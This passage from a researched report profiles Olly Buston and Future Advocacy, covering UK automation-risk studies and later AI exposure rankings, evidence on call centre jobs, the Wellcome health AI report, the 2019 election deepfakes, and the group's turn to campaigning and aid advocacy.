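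Pick and colleagues argued that, in the affected areas, the government should train people for renewable energy jobs, improve transport and broadband, and study tax relief for firms that created jobs. They also wanted to move the business department from London to the north. They did not examine job creation in detail, but they cited research suggesting that new kinds of work were appearing mainly in cities. That concentration may matter more than the automation estimates, which put small towns only about two percentage points worse off than the biggest cities.

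### A different map in 2025

More recent rankings measure AI exposure, the extent to which an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. The polling company Focaldata's *The "collar flip".... what if class politics shifted in the UK?* (2025) combined government exposure scores with census figures on occupations in each constituency in England and Wales. To produce the scores, researchers rated how closely each of a list of human abilities relates to ten uses of AI, such as language modelling, translation and image recognition. They then scored each occupation according to the abilities it needs.

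The five most exposed seats were Richmond Park, Hampstead and Highgate, Cities of London and Westminster, Battersea, and Wimbledon, all in London and most of them affluent. The least exposed areas included Great Grimsby, Stoke Central and Tipton. The first two had been on Future Advocacy's list of 24 vulnerable seats. Tipton used to belong to West Bromwich West, one of three seats that Pick and colleagues had profiled because their risk was so high.

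Much of the difference comes from the kind of technology each measure covers. PwC tried to anticipate robots and driverless lorries as well as software, so it gave high rates to transport and manufacturing. The exposure scores are based on ten uses of AI, all of which involve software working with words, images, sound or games, so they rate roofers and plasterers as safe and management consultants as the most exposed. Buston had told the House of Lords that the coming revolution was about automating intellectual tasks, but his study mostly highlighted places where people drove, packed and assembled things. Susskind's view that professional work would change as much as manual work fits the newer ranking better.

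The two studies also counted workers differently. The business survey records jobs where the employer is, so the figure for Hayes and Harlington includes Heathrow workers who live elsewhere. Focaldata's census figures probably record workers where they live, since Richmond Park is a residential suburb rather than a centre of employment.

A job can be highly exposed to AI without being likely to disappear. CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), an account of a briefing for British parliamentarians, gives the example of a paralegal, whose job is partly exposed because AI tools can draft case summaries but are little help with interviewing people in person. A firm might then employ fewer paralegals, or the same number might handle more cases. About 70% of British jobs have some exposure in this sense. Focaldata's *March of AI could prompt a white-collar revolt* (2025) blurred the distinction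 between exposure and job loss by treating exposure as "automation risk" and warning that leafy London boroughs faced more trouble than they realised. It cited cuts in graduate recruitment at the big accountancy firms, which the firms attributed to AI, but an exposure score alone can't show which workers will gain and which will lose.

### Whether the warnings have come true

It is too early to score the 2017 forecast, and scoring it will be hard even in the 2030s. PwC expected automation to build up slowly, with only a small effect so far. Localis (2018), a British think tank, summarised later PwC work that predicted a first wave lasting until the early 2020s and affecting only about 2% to 3% of employment.

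Employment figures can't show whether the forecasts were right. The Resolution Foundation's *Adopt adapt and improve* (2022) looked back at Frey and Osborne's forecast about halfway through its twenty years and found that Britain's employment rate had risen every year from 2013 until the pandemic, reaching 76.3% in early 2020. This counts against predictions of mass unemployment by then, but Frey and Osborne, PwC and Future Advocacy had estimated which jobs machines would be able to do, and a country can have many such jobs and still have full employment. A proper test would have to examine what machines can do in each industry. Testing the constituency figures would also mean recalculating them, because Parliament has since redrawn the boundaries.

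Buston's 2016 warning that most British call centre jobs could disappear is easier to check. The constituency study could not have tested it. Official statistics class an independent call centre as administrative services and a bank's own call centre as finance, so a town with many call centres would not have stood out.

In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It also reported that employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries. This supports Buston on the direction of change, but a 5.3% fall in nearly three years is much smaller than the loss of most of the jobs.

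Other evidence is less favourable to him. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was also still growing. That total includes information technology and other office work, so it doesn't directly contradict Revelio's figures.

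The number of call centre jobs Britain has lost is unknown. A decline would not by itself prove Buston right about automation, because companies can also move the jobs abroad, for example from Sunderland to Manila. The workers in Sunderland would need the same help whether their jobs were automated or moved.

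## Deepfakes, health research and client campaigns, 2018 to 2026

Between its 2017 constituency study and the 2020 update, Future Advocacy also researched AI for other organisations and helped release two fake election broadcasts. Buston ran policy work for Jamie Oliver throughout that time. Campaigning for clients gradually became the organisation's main business.

### Health research for the Wellcome Trust

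Future Advocacy's largest known commissioned AI research project was for the Wellcome Trust, a London foundation that funds medical research. Matthew Fenech, Strukelj and Buston wrote the report, *Ethical, Social, and Political Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Health*. One academic contributed to it in April 2018, according to a University of Edinburgh record. Fenech, who led the project, had spent ten years as a hospital doctor and specialised in diabetes.

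The team interviewed clinicians, technologists and ethicists, held focus groups with patients and commissioned a survey of British adults. They arrived at ten sets of questions, which Fenech and Buston later listed and updated in *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020). Four were about patients: how AI would change their relationships with doctors, what they wanted from it, whether it would widen health inequalities, and whether the new information it produced should always be used. Four were about the technology: how it would affect the use of medical data, whether anyone could explain its results, how an algorithm's decision differed from a person's, and what made an algorithm and its makers trustworthy. The last two were about regulation and about partnerships between the health service and private companies. The questions on regulation included what duty of care developers of medical algorithms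 have, and how to regulate algorithms that keep changing as they learn.

In the survey, fewer than half of respondents (45%) agreed that AI should help diagnose disease. Only 17% wanted it to take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news, and 63% opposed this. Fenech and Buston took this as a sign that the public distinguishes carefully between medical tasks. The gap is large enough to support this interpretation, but breaking bad news is an extreme example, and people who objected to it might have been happy for AI to write up their notes.

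In MDDUS's *Dr Robot will see you now* (2018), an interview for newly qualified doctors, Fenech recalled writing a blog post that said robots would make better doctors than people. He now thought a machine might be better at diagnosis but saw no sign that it could match a compassionate human at the rest of the job. He had been impressed by "Oli the elephant", a chatbot at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool that answered children's questions about blood tests and operations. Some of the report's questions applied to it, such as whether a child knows that Oli is a machine, and what it should do when a child tells it something sensitive. Oli told children to speak to a parent or a health professional about sensitive matters.

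The report was better at identifying problems than at solving them, but Fenech and Buston took firmer positions in their 2020 paper. They pointed out that doctors' brains are "black boxes" too, just like opaque algorithms, and that people are good at inventing reasons for decisions after making them. A patient can question a doctor, however, so Fenech and Buston preferred to ask for fuller explanations where the risk was higher, rather than demand a complete account of every system. Their one strict rule was that patients must always know when an algorithm is making or supporting a decision about them. Their position was more permissive than that of the House of Lords committee, which had thought regulators might need to prohibit some opaque systems.

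They also thought it reasonable for clinicians to be liable for mistakes while AI tools only assisted them, and for manufacturers to take on more of the liability as the tools became more autonomous. On inequality, they cited an American algorithm for allocating care, under which black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. Heart imaging could have a similar problem, because most advanced scans come from leading hospitals in rich countries, and a system trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else.

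In the 2018 report, the team worried that health regulators might clash with the new bodies governments were setting up to oversee AI. Two years later Fenech and Buston acknowledged that these bodies had left health to the established regulators, but still found the rules uncertain because so many regulators shared responsibility.

They also wrote that there was "no sign of anything approaching artificial general intelligence", meaning a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. This was a common view in April 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. The view helps explain why Future Advocacy concentrated on consent, bias and jobs rather than the risk of losing control of very capable machines.

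The paper is weaker evidence of Buston's own thinking than his testimony to the Lords. According to its statement of contributions, Fenech and Buston both did the original research, but Fenech wrote the paper and Buston reviewed and approved it for publication. Fenech had also joined Ada Health, which develops medical AI tools, in September 2019. He disclosed the job, which gave him a stake in how governments regulated such tools.

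In its May 2018 briefing *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics listed the 2018 report alongside reports from the House of Lords and the Royal Society.

### Work for the NHS and the World Wide Web Foundation

Future Advocacy influenced government guidance more directly through NHSX, the unit then in charge of digital policy for the National Health Service. The health department had already published a code of conduct for companies developing data-driven health technology, but developers wanted to know how to follow it. NHSX responded in October 2019 with a guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, and Fenech and Buston described Future Advocacy's contribution to it.

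Future Advocacy worked on the code's seventh principle, which covered openness and the safe introduction of algorithms into existing health services. It directed developers to existing tools rather than writing new rules. One was the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, which helps a team to be open about how it collects, stores, uses and shares data. Another was a method, based on work at the Alan Turing Institute, for setting out whom a product would affect and how. This modest work is the clearest case of the organisation's ideas on AI entering an official British document. It is unclear whether NHSX paid for it.

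Future Advocacy says it produced AI research for the World Wide Web Foundation, which campaigned for wider access to the internet, but gives no title. The best match is a white paper on AI in low- and middle-income countries, one of three that the foundation commissioned with money from the Ford Foundation and announced in *Opportunities and risks in emerging technologies* (2017). The connection is probable but not certain, because the announcement mentions unnamed "partners" but not Future Advocacy.

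The white paper drew on interviews with more than two dozen experts and practitioners in those countries. It argued that most research on AI's social effects was about rich countries, although poorer ones faced many of the same risks, often to a greater extent. According to a summary in URENIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), it called for stronger links between developers in rich and poor countries and a voice for poorer countries in decisions about AI. It also called for good-quality open data, with protection against misuse of personal information, and more use of AI for the public good, especially for marginalised groups. If Future Advocacy did write the paper, it was the closest Buston's AI work came to his earlier career in development.

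In another description of itself, Future Advocacy also lists the Open Data Institute and the Pathways for Prosperity Commission, which Melinda Gates co-chaired, as research clients. The work it did for them is unknown.

### The election deepfakes

On 12 November 2019, a month before a general election, Future Advocacy and the artist Bill Posters released two deepfakes, videos in which AI made real people appear to say things they never said. In one, the Conservative prime minister, Boris Johnson, urged people to vote for his Labour opponent, Jeremy Corbyn, and in the other, Corbyn endorsed Johnson. Each then revealed that he was a fake and warned viewers about unregulated technology. Bill Posters' *‘Deep Fakes’ of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), the press release, described the videos as the first deepfakes of candidates to appear during a live election.

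Bill Posters called the series "partly political" broadcasts, a pun on the party political broadcasts that British television gives to the main parties. He thanked the impressionist Darren Altman and two people at CannyAI, a company that alters video with AI. Altman probably supplied the voices, and the software made the politicians' faces match the words.

Speaking for Future Advocacy, Areeq Chowdhury, the head of its think tank, said politicians had ignored years of warnings about online disinformation and left the problem to technology companies, although protecting democracy was Parliament's job. He said the organisation aimed to "use shock and humour to educate the public" and to put pressure on lawmakers. Buston led the organisation and presumably approved the project, but the press release doesn't mention him, and there is no other evidence that he devised it.

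Chowdhury asked all parties to work together on new laws against deepfakes, fake news and "dark" political adverts, which only their targets see. Future Advocacy also used the videos to collect policy ideas from the public. Posters was more specific. He wanted the parties to adopt the recommendations of two official inquiries, a parliamentary committee's into fake news and the Information Commissioner's into Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used Facebook data for political targeting. He also wanted the government to ban micro-targeted advertising, which uses personal data to choose who sees each message, and to make Facebook and Google stop running political adverts, as Twitter had just decided to do.

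These demands were vaguer than the country-by-country ones Buston had made at Oxfam and ONE. Chowdhury named no bill, minister or deadline, and Parliament could not have passed a law until after the election. The campaign was much more successful at getting attention. The BBC, CNN, *The Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Telegraph* were among the outlets that Posters listed as covering it. Future Advocacy later boasted that it "broke the internet" with the videos, but coverage is not evidence that voters became better at spotting fakes or that any party changed its policy.

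The campaign risked spreading the kind of deception it warned against, since anyone could cut a video before the reveal and pass it on as genuine. The choice of message reduced this risk, because few people would believe that Johnson wanted Corbyn to be prime minister. The campaign's effect on trust is more troubling. Chowdhury feared that deepfakes would "totally undermine trust in audiovisual content", but teaching people to doubt convincing video can also undermine trust, and may help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Future Advocacy could reply that people needed to learn this doubt before someone used a deepfake to deceive them. It is not known whether the videos made viewers more discerning or just more cynical.

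The videos count as deepfakes under the usual broad definition, since AI helped to make real people appear to say things they had not said. A narrower definition might exclude them because they also relied on a human impressionist and altered footage. Posters needed an artist's team, a specialist company and a professional mimic to make them, so they showed what skilled people could do in 2019, but not that a prankster could do the same at home.

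The choice of victims is a more serious problem. Most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and nearly all of those used women's faces without their consent. These women were already being harmed, while the danger to British elections was still largely a prediction. The press release doesn't mention them. Chowdhury's call to protect society from deepfakes was broad enough to include them, but the other demands, on political advertising and the use of voters' data, would have done little for them. Future Advocacy probably chose two famous men in an election campaign because they would attract more news coverage.

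### Campaigning for Jamie Oliver

The NFU biography implies that Buston began leading Oliver's work on policy and government relations in about 2015. If so, he was already doing it when he published *An Intelligent Future?* and gave evidence to the Lords. The biography names two campaigns, #AdEnough and #SaveOurStandards.

Jamie Oliver launched #AdEnough in 2018 to restrict junk food advertising to children. Supporters posted photographs of themselves with their hands over their eyes, and the main demand was to keep such adverts off television before 9pm. Parliament legislated for this in the Health and Care Act 2022, which also restricted paid online adverts for unhealthy food. After several delays, the rules took effect in January 2026. Companies can still advertise a brand as long as the advert doesn't show an identifiable unhealthy product.

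#SaveOurStandards was about trade after Brexit. Campaigners feared that a deal with the United States, in particular, would let in food produced in ways that British law forbids, such as chicken washed in chlorine. They wanted a legal guarantee that imports would meet British standards. In 2020 the House of Commons rejected amendments to that effect. The government agreed instead to report to Parliament on how new trade deals would affect standards, and it gave an advisory commission on trade and farming a basis in law. This gave Parliament more information about trade deals, but it did not amount to the guarantee the campaigners had wanted.

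Buston's share in these results cannot be measured. Health charities had wanted advertising limits for years, and the NFU ran its own large campaign on food standards. Government relations work is also done mostly through private meetings and letters. The biography shows that he worked on both campaigns, but not what he did.

### From think tank to agency

In the 2020 health paper, Future Advocacy described itself as "an independent think tank" that worked on the responsible use of new technology. Chowdhury's title in 2019, head of think tank, suggests that research was by then only one part of the organisation. By 2022 the NFU biography called it an advocacy, campaigning and communications agency. It still describes itself that way. *Future Advocacy*, a listing in the software company Engaging Networks' partner directory, calls it a "full-spectrum" agency with offices in London, Brussels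 and Berlin.

Future Advocacy's clients have included the men's health charity Movember, the Elton John AIDS Foundation, WaterAid, the World Food Programme and Islamic Relief. Several others, such as ECPAT International and the Brave Movement, campaign against child sexual abuse. Its client lists don't give dates or separate current clients from previous ones.

Future Advocacy's best documented recent project is about foreign aid. In a 2025 advertisement for a job in Brussels, it described a "Strategic Communications and Advocacy Lab", funded by the Gates Foundation, that would try to change how people talk about aid and make it easier for governments to support it. The person hired would pitch stories to journalists and recruit "unexpected champions" of aid. The Gates Foundation also awarded $701,633 to More in Common, a group that researches public opinion, to work with the lab on new methods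 of advocacy (Gates Foundation, *More in Common*, 2024).

Future Advocacy reported a Gates Foundation grant of about €3.25 million for 2024 in the lobby register of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (2025). The grant was for work to persuade Germans that aid serves their country's strategic interests. The entry names Buston as one of two people who represent the organisation to German decision-makers, and it lists only one subject, development policy.

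Future Advocacy says in the same entry that it does no lobbying and doesn't work on specific laws, although it contacts decision-makers by email, by telephone and in person. Approaching politicians to win their support for aid is lobbying in the everyday sense, but the two statements are compatible if lobbying means trying to change particular legislation. The wording may reflect American tax law, which uses roughly that meaning when it restricts what private foundations can pay for.

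Buston is again working on aid, as he did at ONE, but with a different argument. In 2009 he told Italy to keep its promises because Africans were hungry. The German project presents aid as a way to improve security, reduce displacement and migration, and prevent pandemics. That may persuade voters who are unmoved by poverty abroad, but it also gives governments a reason to spend the money where it serves their own interests rather than where people are poorest.

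### Buston's present roles

Buston was almost certainly still chief executive in early 2026. A job advertisement from that time, Future Advocacy's *Research, Advocacy and Communications Coordinator*, doesn't name the "Founder/CEO", but the career it describes is Buston's. It includes his year at Labour, so he doesn't always leave that out, and gives his Walk Free title as "Movement Director". The latest official record that names him is the German entry of December 2025. Future Advocacy was listed as active at Companies House in May 2024, and the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that it updated its registration on 29 June 2026.

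In 2022 Buston also sat on the data ethics advisory board of Profusion, a data consultancy, and was a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts. Whether he still holds either position is unconfirmed.

His current work on AI seems to be mainly about using it in campaigns. In 2025 Future Advocacy offered clients training in the ethical use of AI for advocacy, and in early 2026 it wanted recruits who were excited about using AI tools ethically. Future Advocacy says on an undated events page that Buston "has been named a top UK AI influencer", but not by whom or when. His last known publications on AI policy are the automation update of February 2020 and the health paper of April 2020.
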